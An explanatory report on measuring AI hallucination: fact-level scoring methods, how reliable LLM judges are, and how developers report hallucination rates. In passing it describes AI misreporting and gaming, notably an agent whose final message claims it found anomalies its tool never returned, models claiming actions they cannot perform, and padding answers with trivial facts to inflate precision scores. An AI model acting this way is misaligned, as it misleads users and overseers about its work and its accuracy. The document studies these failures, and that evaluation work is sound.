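To test the method, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The table also gives the D-FActScore from an automatic version, which used GPT-3.5 to group the facts and ChatGPT to check them.

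| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

For Llama, the share of unsupported facts rises from 5.2% to 21.6%. Llama and Tulu also swap places in the ranking. Llama copied more sentences from the search results, which gave it facts that were accurate individually, but it mixed up people more often. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

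These are older models, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary biographies. The automatic version ranks the models correctly but misses many of the errors it was designed to catch, and it finds a drop of only 8.9 points for Llama instead of 16.4.

### How much context to add

SAFE and VeriScore rewrite claims so that they make sense by themselves, which is called decontextualisation. Kartáč and colleagues give the extraction model everything in the response since the last heading, and only two of their 120 passages still had an unresolved reference.

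Adding only the name would not help with the Hanley biography, because "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of another man with that name. A checker can find the error if the claim also identifies him as the swimmer, since "The swimmer Dick Hanley died in 1970" is false.

However, each added detail could be wrong. Suppose a program rewrites "It is 412 metres long" as "The Tarrow Bridge, which opened in 1913, is 412 metres long". If the source supports the length but contradicts the date, the response loses credit for both the date and the correct length. Replacing "It" with "The Tarrow Bridge" would have been enough.

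Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose two criteria to balance these risks. Decontextuality is how well a claim stands alone, and minimality is how little information is added to make it do so. They use the term "molecular fact" for a claim that meets both criteria. They report that molecular facts add little information and still give good checking accuracy when a name or reference is ambiguous.

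Choosing the right amount of context for each atomic fact is hard because it depends on facts outside the response. For example, two people are named Dick Hanley, but an extraction model without that information has no basis for adding "the swimmer" to a claim about one of them.

### False links between true facts

A sentence can be false even if all its parts are true. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are correct, but the second doesn't cause the first. A program that extracts the two facts and drops "because" would give the sentence a perfect score. D-FActScore doesn't solve this problem, and Chiang and Lee wrote in 2024 that earlier metrics didn't evaluate it either.

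Splitting can also remove information about time and contrast. The Tarrow response says that the bridge "has carried trains since it opened". If the program extracts only "The Tarrow Bridge carries trains", evidence that a railway was built across it last year would support the claim, even though the original statement would be false. Hu and colleagues examined cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the errors they list include missing causal, comparative and contrastive relations.

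Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having the extraction model work through four steps:

1. Find the part of the sentence that evidence could confirm or refute.
2. Rewrite it so that it makes sense by itself.
3. List any relations that matter to its meaning, such as cause, time, comparison or negation.
4. Split it into claims that preserve those relations.

Without extra training, these instructions gave an average F1 of 69.2%, slightly below the 69.8% for VeriScore's prompt on the same model. Most of the improvement to 71.8% came from training. These figures cover all kinds of errors, so they don't measure how many false relations the method catches.

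If a claim includes the relation between two facts, an error in the relation makes the whole claim count as wrong. When "Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, so Tokyo has 14 million people" is checked as one claim, it scores 0/1, and the two correct facts get no credit. Checking the two facts and the causal link as three separate claims would give 2/3 and show the evaluator that the error is in the link.

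### Trivial facts and dangerous ones

Factual precision counts every claim equally, so a model can raise its score by adding trivial facts. Suppose the Tarrow response also states that the Tarrow Bridge is a bridge, that it has a designer, that it opened in the twentieth century and that it is more than 400 metres long, all of which the source supports. The score rises from 2/4 to 6/8 and the apparent hallucination rate falls from 50% to 25%, but the response still contains the wrong date and the unsupported claim about trains.

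Adding t supported facts to a response with S supported facts out of N changes its score from S/N to (S + t)/(N + t), which approaches 1 as t grows. Training on such a score can therefore encourage models to add filler. The number of unsupported claims stays the same, so reporting it beside the percentage would expose the padding.

Core, a method by Jiang and colleagues, filters the list of claims before scoring. Kartáč and colleagues say it selects unique and informative claims. According to Hu and colleagues, it keeps only the key claims by using mutual information, a statistical measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In the padded Tarrow response, "The Tarrow Bridge has a designer" repeats part of the claim about Ada Finch, and "The Tarrow Bridge is a bridge" gives almost no information. If the filter removed all four additions, the score would return to 2/4.

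Filtering can also remove claims that matter. Kartáč and colleagues cite a study of medical answers in which Core and VeriScore often left claims out, while FActScore kept redundant, incomplete and invented ones. Core also doesn't distinguish a harmless error from a dangerous one if both claims are informative.

VetScore, the veterinary checker, keeps all the claims but gives them different weights. A language model rates how much harm could result if each claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is correct. With wᵢ as the rating of claim i, the score is

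VetScore = (sum of wᵢ^2.426 over supported claims) / (sum of wᵢ^2.426 over all claims).

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that claims rated 5 would have half the total weight in a text with equally many claims at each level.

As an invented example, take a passage with an unsupported drug dose rated 5 and three supported details rated 1. Here is how each score changes after four more supported details rated 1:

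| | Original passage | With four more details |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| VetScore | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The extra details still raise VetScore, but it stays very low because the dose has most of the weight. Kartáč and colleagues also define an unnormalised version, which adds up the weights of the unsupported claims. Supported filler doesn't change this version, but longer texts tend to score higher on it because they have more claims that could be unsupported.

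Veterinary students and practitioners labelled 4,986 claims to test the method. They agreed less about harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) than about support (0.62). Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The researchers then compared scores calculated from the human labels with the automatic scores.

Weighting claims by harm clearly helped only the unnormalised score. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, that score's rank correlation with the human-based score was 0.74 with harm ratings and 0.67 without them. For the normalised score of each passage, the correlation was 0.76 with the ratings and 0.77 without. One reason is that the weights cancel in the normalised score when all the claims in a passage have the same verdict, so the score is 1 or 0 whatever the ratings are.

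The human-based score uses the same formula as VetScore, so these correlations test the ratings and verdicts that go into the formula. They don't show that the formula matches an expert's view of how dangerous a passage is, because Kartáč and colleagues didn't ask the experts to rate whole passages.

### Opinions and advice

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, to avoid penalising opinions and advice. Bouchard and colleagues filter claims after extraction, using a language model to label each one objective or subjective and counting only the objective ones towards the score.

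It's hard to tell from overall accuracy whether a filter that removes opinions works. In *Factcheck-Bench*, annotators labelled 661 of 678 claims as factual, so a filter that labelled every claim factual would be right 97.5% of the time. An evaluator needs to know how many opinions the filter catches and how many factual claims it removes by mistake.

The second kind of error can hide hallucinations. Opinions and advice often contain factual claims, as in "The best way to see the bridge is from one of its trains". If a filter discards the whole sentence as an opinion, the program never checks whether the bridge has trains. The first step in Magomere and colleagues' method reduces this risk by keeping any part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute.

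In medicine, a filter that removes advice could remove a drug dose, which is both a recommendation and a claim that a source can support or contradict. Kartáč and colleagues therefore decided against filtering. Purely subjective statements are rare in veterinary answers, so keeping them does little harm compared with missing a dangerous dose.

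## How do LLM judges detect hallucination, and how often are they right?

Many atomic-fact checkers use an LLM judge for their last step, but a judge can also assess a whole answer at once. An evaluator can change what the judge looks for by rewriting a few lines of the prompt. What the judge can detect depends largely on whether it receives a reference answer, a source document or only the question.

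### Judging with a reference answer

Here is a short prompt for the invented bridge:

> Question: When did the Tarrow Bridge open?
>
> Reference answer: 1931
>
> Answer to grade: I think it opened in 1913.
>
> Reply CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED.

The judge can detect that 1913 doesn't match 1931, and unlike ROUGE-L it can accept a long sentence that contains the right year. But it can't detect a misprint in the reference. If the answer also mentioned trains, the judge would have no evidence for or against that claim, so it would have to ignore it or rely on what it learned in training.

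The three labels come from the grader for SimpleQA, which OpenAI published with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They work roughly as follows:

- CORRECT: the answer contains the information in the reference and nothing that contradicts it.
- INCORRECT: the answer contradicts the reference, even if the model hedges.
- NOT_ATTEMPTED: the answer neither gives the information nor contradicts it, for example because the model says it doesn't know.

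The grader accepts numbers that round to the reference figure. If the reference is "120k", it accepts 115k and 124k but not 113k. It also accepts a correct answer when the model expresses uncertainty. In an example that *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025) reproduces, a model names Barack Obama's daughters but adds that it isn't sure, and the answer still counts as CORRECT.

A wrong answer is INCORRECT even if the model hedges, as in "I think it opened in 1913." The annotators of *Halluscoring 2026* would have recorded this as an ordinary error rather than a hallucination because the model hedged. The share of INCORRECT labels can therefore be higher than the hallucination rate under a definition that takes confidence into account.

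Researchers also keep the three labels but change the rules for assigning them, so two papers can use the same labels to count different things. *Cortex* (2026) tells the judge to mark incomplete answers INCORRECT, which means a model that names only one of a bridge's two designers gets the same label as a model that invents one. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the judge to ignore hedging and to treat even a random guess as an attempt.

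*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) combines the labels into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a judge labels 40 answers CORRECT, 30 INCORRECT and 30 NOT_ATTEMPTED, the two shares are 40/100 and 40/70, and F1 is 0.47. An evaluator estimating hallucination needs the INCORRECT label, which in this example covers 30% of all questions or 43% of attempts. The paper also lists cases that graders find hard, such as an approximately correct number or an answer that corrects a mistaken assumption in the question.

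### Judging with a source document

A judge with a source can check claims that no reference answer covers:

> Source: The Tarrow Bridge, designed by Ada Finch, opened in 1931. It is 412 metres long.
>
> Claim: The Tarrow Bridge has carried trains since it opened.
>
> Using only the source, reply SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED or NOT MENTIONED.

The correct reply is NOT MENTIONED, which corresponds to "neutral" in an entailment model, because nothing in the source shows whether trains use the bridge. The words "using only the source" are meant to stop the judge from accepting a claim based on outside knowledge, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

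Longer prompts can define finer distinctions. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro made while citing YouTube videos. Their judges received each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They also received the rest of Gemini's response, but could use it only to work out what words like "it" referred to. The prompt let them accept logical consequences, such as a claim about hiking when the transcript describes a walk in the woods, but not specific details missing from the text. A separate label, OVERSTATED, covered claims that turned "might" into "is" or "some" into "all".

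### Judging with only the question

Without a reference or a source, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training:

> Question: When did the Tarrow Bridge open?
>
> Proposed answer: 1913
>
> Based on your own knowledge, is the answer correct? Reply yes or no.

The bridge is invented, so either reply would be a guess. Adding "cannot tell" as a third option would at least let the evaluator count such cases separately. The method works better for well-known facts, but the evaluator cannot directly check which facts the judge has learned.

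Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5-mini to label answers for training hallucination detectors. When the judge flagged an answer after comparing it with a reference, they ran the judge again without the reference and discarded the answer if it was now labeled correct. This removed about 3% of TriviaQA answers but 18% to 25% of SQuAD answers. SQuAD's questions are about particular passages, which the models had not received, so some probably have more than one defensible answer.

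LongFact has no reference answers, so both verdicts came from the judge's own knowledge, and the discard rate was 1.4% to 6.6%. This low rate isn't evidence of accuracy because, as Fujikawa and Sato point out, verdicts based on the same knowledge conflict less often.

A judge with web search can look for evidence, as SAFE and VeriScore do for each claim. This is like judging with a supplied source, except that the judge chooses the source. It may find a page that repeats a misprint, or it may find nothing, which doesn't show that the claim is false. If the evaluator saves the pages, a person can later check whether they justify the verdict.

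### How often judges agree with people

Several recent studies compared judges with human labels. Fujikawa and Sato tested GPT-5-mini as a judge on answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked models to write programs that can't exist, such as ones that use an unpublished software package, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the responses. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, studied records of AI agents working through industrial maintenance tasks step by step.

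| Outputs | Evidence the judge had | Cases | Agreement | Kappa | Hallucinations caught | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA answers | Reference answer | 1,853 | 95.3% | 0.91 | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| Code | Note on why the request is impossible | 138 | 94% | 0.91 | 93% | 5% |
| Video-search claims, second annotator | Transcript and other text | 101 | 90–95% | 0.80–0.90 | 85–100% | 5–9% |
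| Video-search claims, first annotator | Transcript and other text | 102 | 80–90% | – | – | – |
| Agent records | Expected answer and agent's steps | 224 | 78.6% | 0.46 | 92% | 51% |

The video search ranges cover three judges: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The kappas for TruthfulQA and video search can be calculated from the published counts.

Some of the spread arises because the evidence left some judges with more to work out than others. In the code study, the judge received a one-sentence note, for example that nobody had ever published a certain package, so it only had to check whether the response used that package. Most of its disagreements with people were about possible requests where a model had used a real package but invented part of its interface. The notes didn't list what each real package could do.

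The video judges had less complete evidence because a transcript leaves out whatever appears only on screen. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos themselves for 997 claims, about half of which the text-only check had found unsupported. It accepted 62.6% of the 997, so roughly a quarter of the claims that had seemed unsupported may have had support in the video.

The agent records were harder to judge. In one, an agent looking for anomalies in a chiller's water flow said in its final message that it had found some, although the detection tool had returned nothing. A judge can notice this only by comparing the last step with an earlier one. The judge missed 14 of 17 cases in which an agent referred to something that didn't exist or had never happened, and 17 of 21 cases of faulty reasoning. It did much better on skipped steps and wrong facts.

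People found hallucinations in 68% of the agent records, so flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.812. The judge scored 0.855. It flagged 36 of the 71 records in which people found no hallucination. Badave and colleagues define hallucination broadly enough to include stopping early and answering the wrong question, which allows more disagreement than a check of factual claims.

### How sampling and labelling affect agreement

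The 95.3% agreement with human labels on TruthfulQA comes from a filtered sample. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers and discarded 147 that the judge had flagged but then accepted on a second check. If they had kept those answers as flagged, agreement would have been 88.3% if people had labelled them all correct and 95.7% if people had labelled them all wrong. In the first case, the judge would have flagged 20.4% of correct answers. An evaluator who uses the judge without the second check should expect agreement between 88.3% and 95.7%.

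The samples for video search contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and flagged, although it flagged only 4% to 6% of claims in the full dataset. This balance makes false alarms easy to study but provides little information about misses. The second annotator found no errors among the 50 claims that Gemini had accepted, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of all accepted claims could be unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims, Gemini would correctly flag about 45 and could miss as many as 55, so its recall could be below 50% in practice, even though it was 100% in the sample.

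Sampling can also make a judge look worse, for example when researchers deliberately pick disputed answers, as Janiak and colleagues did for their human check.

The labelling procedure also matters, because a person who has seen the judge's verdict may be more inclined to agree with it. Dasu and colleagues first labelled the code responses without seeing the verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. This second look can correct human mistakes, but it can only raise agreement, because nobody re-examines the cases where the person and the judge made the same mistake. The published 94% was measured after the second look.

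Badave and colleagues describe their human review as blind, but the files they gave reviewers included the judge's evaluation, with an instruction to ignore it at first. The reviewers still disagreed with the judge on more than a fifth of the records.

People labelled the TruthfulQA answers independently of the judge, so its verdicts could not have influenced the labels. But TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and a judge may have learned the questions and answers in training. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers mostly validate judges on public benchmarks and that nobody has thoroughly measured how much this inflates the results.

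Agreement varies just as much within a single field. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often had moderate to strong agreement with medical experts, but agreement differed substantially between tasks. How well judges agree with experts on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well they will agree on another.

### Correct answers that judges reject

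As a judge on TruthfulQA, GPT-5-mini missed only 4 of 873 false answers (0.46%) but flagged 83 of 980 correct ones (8.5%). According to Fujikawa and Sato, the correct answers it flagged were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. These errors had little effect on the overall share of answers rated false, which was 51.4% by the judge and 47.1% by people, because about half of the answers were false.

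As with other proxies, the same error rates would matter much more for a better model. If 5% of the model's answers were false, the judge would label 13% false. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the overall rate, but not the individual verdicts.

Strictness about wording has a similar effect. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 video-search claims that the first annotator considered supported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think the model applied the OVERSTATED label to borderline claims that a person accepted.

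### Falsehoods that the judge also believes

A judge without evidence will probably accept a false answer that it would have given itself, and the code study suggests that models can share such errors. When Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that doesn't exist, 16 responded as if it did. Eleven of the study's 270 impossible requests fooled all 17 models. If one of those models had served as the judge without the note or a list of published packages, it would probably have accepted many of the others' inventions.

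Fluent detail can make a hallucination more convincing. One model described a nonexistent package as a Microsoft product, gave an installation command and documented its options. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that LLM judges have the same problem, because their explanations tend to sound plausible even when they are wrong. A judge's explanation can help a person find the relevant passage, but it isn't evidence that the judge used that passage.

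Giving the judge a reference reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines cases where the judge's own knowledge leads it to fail even though the prompt contains the correct answer. An evaluator can test for this by changing some references and checking whether the verdicts change with them.

Evidence can also mislead a judge. Some models in the code study used up their word limit while reasoning and returned no answer. The judge often labelled these empty responses as refusals, apparently because the note said the request was impossible. Dasu and colleagues solved this with a fixed rule that labels such responses before the judge receives them.

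### Favouring related models

Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave higher scores to outputs from their own model family. They add that the effect, which they call preference leakage, can be stronger when developers train the evaluated model on text generated by the judge or a closely related model. Most of this evidence concerns which answers judges score higher, so it doesn't show how often judges miss false claims from related models.

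The video study offers a rough comparison, because Gemini 3 Flash judged claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found 3.8% to 6.0% of them unsupported, depending on the subject, while Grok, from a different developer, found 3.7% to 6.5%. Gemini was therefore no more lenient than Grok, and it agreed with both annotators more often. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the study didn't include claims from other model families.

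Li and colleagues list hiding the source model's name as one remedy. The model's writing style is still visible, so a better test is to use human labels to compare a judge's error rates on output from related and unrelated models.

### Prompt, order and length

Small changes to the prompt can affect what a judge counts as a hallucination, as happened when Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini two sets of instructions. But results stayed consistent when Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello removed the rule that the transcript outranks the title and description.

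*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges: four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On one dataset, where judges choose the better of two answers, swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax model's. Adding harmless padding to an answer also affected the verdicts, though much less for the stronger judges.

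These are tests of preference. A judge that checks one answer at a time cannot be biased by the order of answers, but padding or the order of passages in a long source could still affect it. Li and colleagues recommend randomising the order, controlling for length and repeating the judgement.

Errors are also easier to miss in a long text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted single errors in reports and records from research agents. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately and passed only if it scored the original higher. The best judge passed 47.5% of the tests on reports, 54.5% on tool use and 45.7% on reasoning.

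These percentages show that a planted error often failed to lower the score. A tie counted as a failure, so they don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Some planted errors, such as a poor plan or an off-topic passage, were not hallucinations. Judging one passage or step at a time helped. On reports, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9% and GPT-5.4 from 38.0% to 55.3%. However, judging the whole text worked better for errors that depend on context, such as drifting from the question.

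Fujikawa and Sato's labels for LongFact may show the same weakness. When they asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for longer responses, the average length rose from 241 to 983 tokens, but the share of responses that GPT-5-mini flagged fell from 13.2% to 5.1%. A response four times as long has more chances to contain an error, so the judge may have missed more errors. However, the prompts also asked for different numbers of topics, so the responses may have become more accurate.

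### What changes when the judge is replaced

All three video judges agreed on whether a claim was supported in 87.7% of cases, largely because most claims were supported and every judge accepted them. GPT-5.2 still reported two to three times as many unsupported claims as the other two judges. On general-knowledge questions, it marked 18.7% of claims as unsupported. Most of the gap between judges came from the OVERSTATED label, which accounted for 60% to 66% of GPT-5.2's flags.

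One transcript states that certain nail abnormalities become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that they become less severe. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this claim OVERSTATED, GPT-5.2 labelled it UNVERIFIABLE and Grok accepted it.

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared each judge with the next larger or newer one. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a reliable improvement only from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest, and only on two of the four datasets. No judge was the best on all four, and on one dataset the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9%, below the smallest model's 77.9%.

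If an evaluator switches judges between two versions of a product, a change in the hallucination rate could come from either the product or the judge. The evaluator can separate the two by running both judges on the old version's outputs. This requires keeping those outputs and access to the exact version of the old judge, which can be difficult when the judge is a commercial model that its developer can withdraw.

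### Panels of judges

Taking a majority vote among several judges seems an obvious way to reduce errors. If three judges are each right with probability p and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But judges tend to fail on the same cases. Yang and colleagues measured this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the votes on a case are always right or wrong together. When they sampled several verdicts from the same MiniMax model on one dataset, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71. For Qwen3 models it was 0.94 to 0.97.

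Their formula for correlated votes lets the chance of a right verdict vary from case to case, following a beta distribution with mean p. If p is 0.8 and the correlation between votes, ρ, is 0.7, a panel of three is right 80.5% of the time, so two extra judges add half a percentage point. On two datasets, the formula for independent errors was off from the panels' real accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 points, while the formula with correlation was off by less than one point.

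Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. In the video study, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok agreed on more than 96% of claims, so a majority vote among the three judges would almost always match their verdict, regardless of GPT-5.2's. The vote would produce nearly the same rate as Gemini alone but require three times as many model calls. Split votes can still help identify claims that a person should check, but they miss any mistake that all the judges share.

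Letting judges debate had larger effects. When Yang and colleagues paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points from the first round to the final decision. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the debate, because their program counted an unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. The program didn't save the replies, so nobody can check how often that happened.

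### Are human labels a fair standard?

All the agreement figures treat human labels as correct. Chehbouni and colleagues question this practice with a distinction from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. Researchers usually argue that a judge is valid because its scores correlate with people's scores, but that argument fails if those people were measuring something else.

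Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers tested LLM judges against those ratings but gave the judges different definitions of fluency, different scales and only one summary at a time. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges mix up separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance, and sometimes apply a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt. A hallucination judge with the same problem would mark down a claim because it is badly written.

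One defence of LLM judges is that people disagree too, and it holds for some tasks but not others. Two annotators who labelled the same 49 video-search claims agreed on 87.8% of them, while all three judges agreed with the second annotator on at least 90% of a different sample. Yang and colleagues found that the best judge reached a kappa of 0.620 with human labels on a set of technical answers, compared with 0.562 between people. On another dataset, the best judge reached 0.753, compared with 0.920 between people.

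Agreement with human labels, even where it holds, shows only that a judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that a judge's correlation with people can look artificially high when the human labels are uncertain. A judge and a hurried annotator may also agree because both overlooked the same false date.

Evidence can settle disagreements about hallucination more often than disagreements about fluency. If one annotator accepts 1913 and another rejects it, the source shows who is right. Researchers can therefore check the evidence to improve the human labels before scoring a judge, as Dasu and colleagues did for the disagreements in their study. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would show how often the person and the judge were both wrong.

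## Which hallucination measures do AI developers report for new models?

Developers usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes the model's tests and known risks. Many cards include hallucination results, but each developer chooses its own prompts and decides what to count. In September 2026 OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, which probably measures false claims about what the model can do. Two months later, a public benchmark reported the same rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on general-knowledge questions.

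### Counting claims and counting responses

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports error rates for individual claims and for whole responses. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. An LLM judge with web access extracted the claims from each response and checked them for major and minor errors. For gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, 4.5% of claims contained an error and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The older model o3 had rates of 12.7% and 22%.

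To validate the judge, OpenAI had people independently assess claims the judge had extracted. The people agreed with the judge on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did.

This validation can't reveal claims that the judge failed to extract or mistakes that the judge and the person both made, as in the code study. The 75% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI picked the claims. If 13% of them were wrong, as with o3, a judge that accepted every claim would agree with a perfect checker 87% of the time.

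OpenAI reported both units again for GPT-5.2, using a judge with web access and thousands of prompts. The news site Aigazine gives these results:

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Hallucination rates are higher per response than per claim because a single incorrect claim is enough to make a response count as hallucinated. The per-response rate measures how often a chatbot's response needs correcting.

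The figures for GPT-5 Thinking don't match those from August 2025. Its share of wrong claims is lower, at 1.1% instead of 4.5%, but its share of responses with a major error is higher, at 7.3% instead of 4.8%. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the judge or the search settings. Rates from different system cards therefore can't show a trend, even when they have the same name.

A relative improvement doesn't show how often a model still makes errors. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant. Van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, reports that responses with at least one factual error became about 68% less common, which could mean a fall from 30% to about 10% or from 3% to about 1%. Van Weelie's summary also describes the result as 68% fewer factual errors. This is a different quantity, because a response that goes from five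 errors to one has 80% fewer errors but still counts as a response with an error.

### Conversations that users flagged

For its next generation of models, OpenAI used a harder set of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details and had the new model respond to the same conversations. It then measured two things:

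- whether the response contains any factual error
- whether the response repeats the error that the user reported

Suppose a user had reported the claim that the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1913. A new response that gives the correct year, 1931, but falsely adds that the bridge was the world's longest would fail the first measure and pass the second.

OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated fewer previously reported errors, especially at settings that allow little reasoning time. The section on hallucination doesn't identify the grader, give the search settings or describe a check against human labels, so it gives less detail about the method than the GPT-5 card did.

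OpenAI warns that error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use, because the conversations are especially prone to hallucination. Selecting such conversations can also distort comparisons between models. If an old and a new model each made errors in 5 of 100 conversations, but in different ones, a test made from the old model's five failures would give the old model an error rate of up to 100% and the new model a rate of 0%, even though both are equally accurate on the full 100. The size of this effect for Astra depends on how many of the reports came from users of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

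Users also report only the errors they notice, so an invented detail about an obscure bridge is less likely to enter the test than a wrong date for a famous event.

OpenAI kept using the test through the autumn. It appears in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

### What the 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra measures

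The best-known figure for Astra comes from a different test, an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. OpenAI lists it under alignment in the results at the end of the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, next to tests of whether the model stays within its instructions.

The main text of the announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misrepresent its own abilities and the tools available to it. This is probably the test that produced the figures of 12.2 and 4.2, since their ratio is 2.9, though OpenAI doesn't say so. For example, a model might claim to have sent an email when it has no access to email. Such a claim is a hallucination, but how often a model makes such claims is weak evidence of how often it gets facts wrong, such as the opening date of a bridge.

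OpenAI also changed the reported rates after publication. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's apparent advantage grew from a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, then returned to 2.9. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run.

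A variation of a few points is large relative to a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, criticised the system card for giving "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The margin of error depends on that number: the 95% margin around 4.2% would be about 1.2 points either way with 1,000 independent items, and about 2.8 points with 200. With only 200 items, chance alone could explain a difference between 4.2% and 2%.

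### Anthropic and Google

According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, which are false claims about what the model has been given, such as a description of a file that nobody attached. Anthropic also tests whether the model accepts a false premise, as in "Why did Ada Finch design the Tarrow Bridge without a roadway?", and whether it abandons a correct answer under pressure. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly all of these measures.

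Separate results are more useful than a combined rate. A company that uses a model to summarise contracts needs to know about input hallucinations, and an average over both kinds would depend on how many questions of each kind the test contained. In its summary of results for a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but gives no rate.

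Google has tended to report scores on factuality benchmarks. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 70.5% on the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which combines tests of grounding, memorised knowledge, search and image questions. Neither score is a hallucination rate. A model can lose points on SimpleQA Verified either by inventing an answer or by declining to answer, and the headline score doesn't separate the two.

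### Three hallucination rates from the same answers

Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate depends on the denominator:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20/100 | 20% |
| Attempted questions | 20/80 | 25% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 20/40 | 50% |

The rate of false answers across all questions measures how often a user who asks similar questions will receive one. The rate among attempted questions indicates how far to trust an answer the model gives. The rate among questions the model did not answer correctly measures how often it guesses wrongly when it could have declined.

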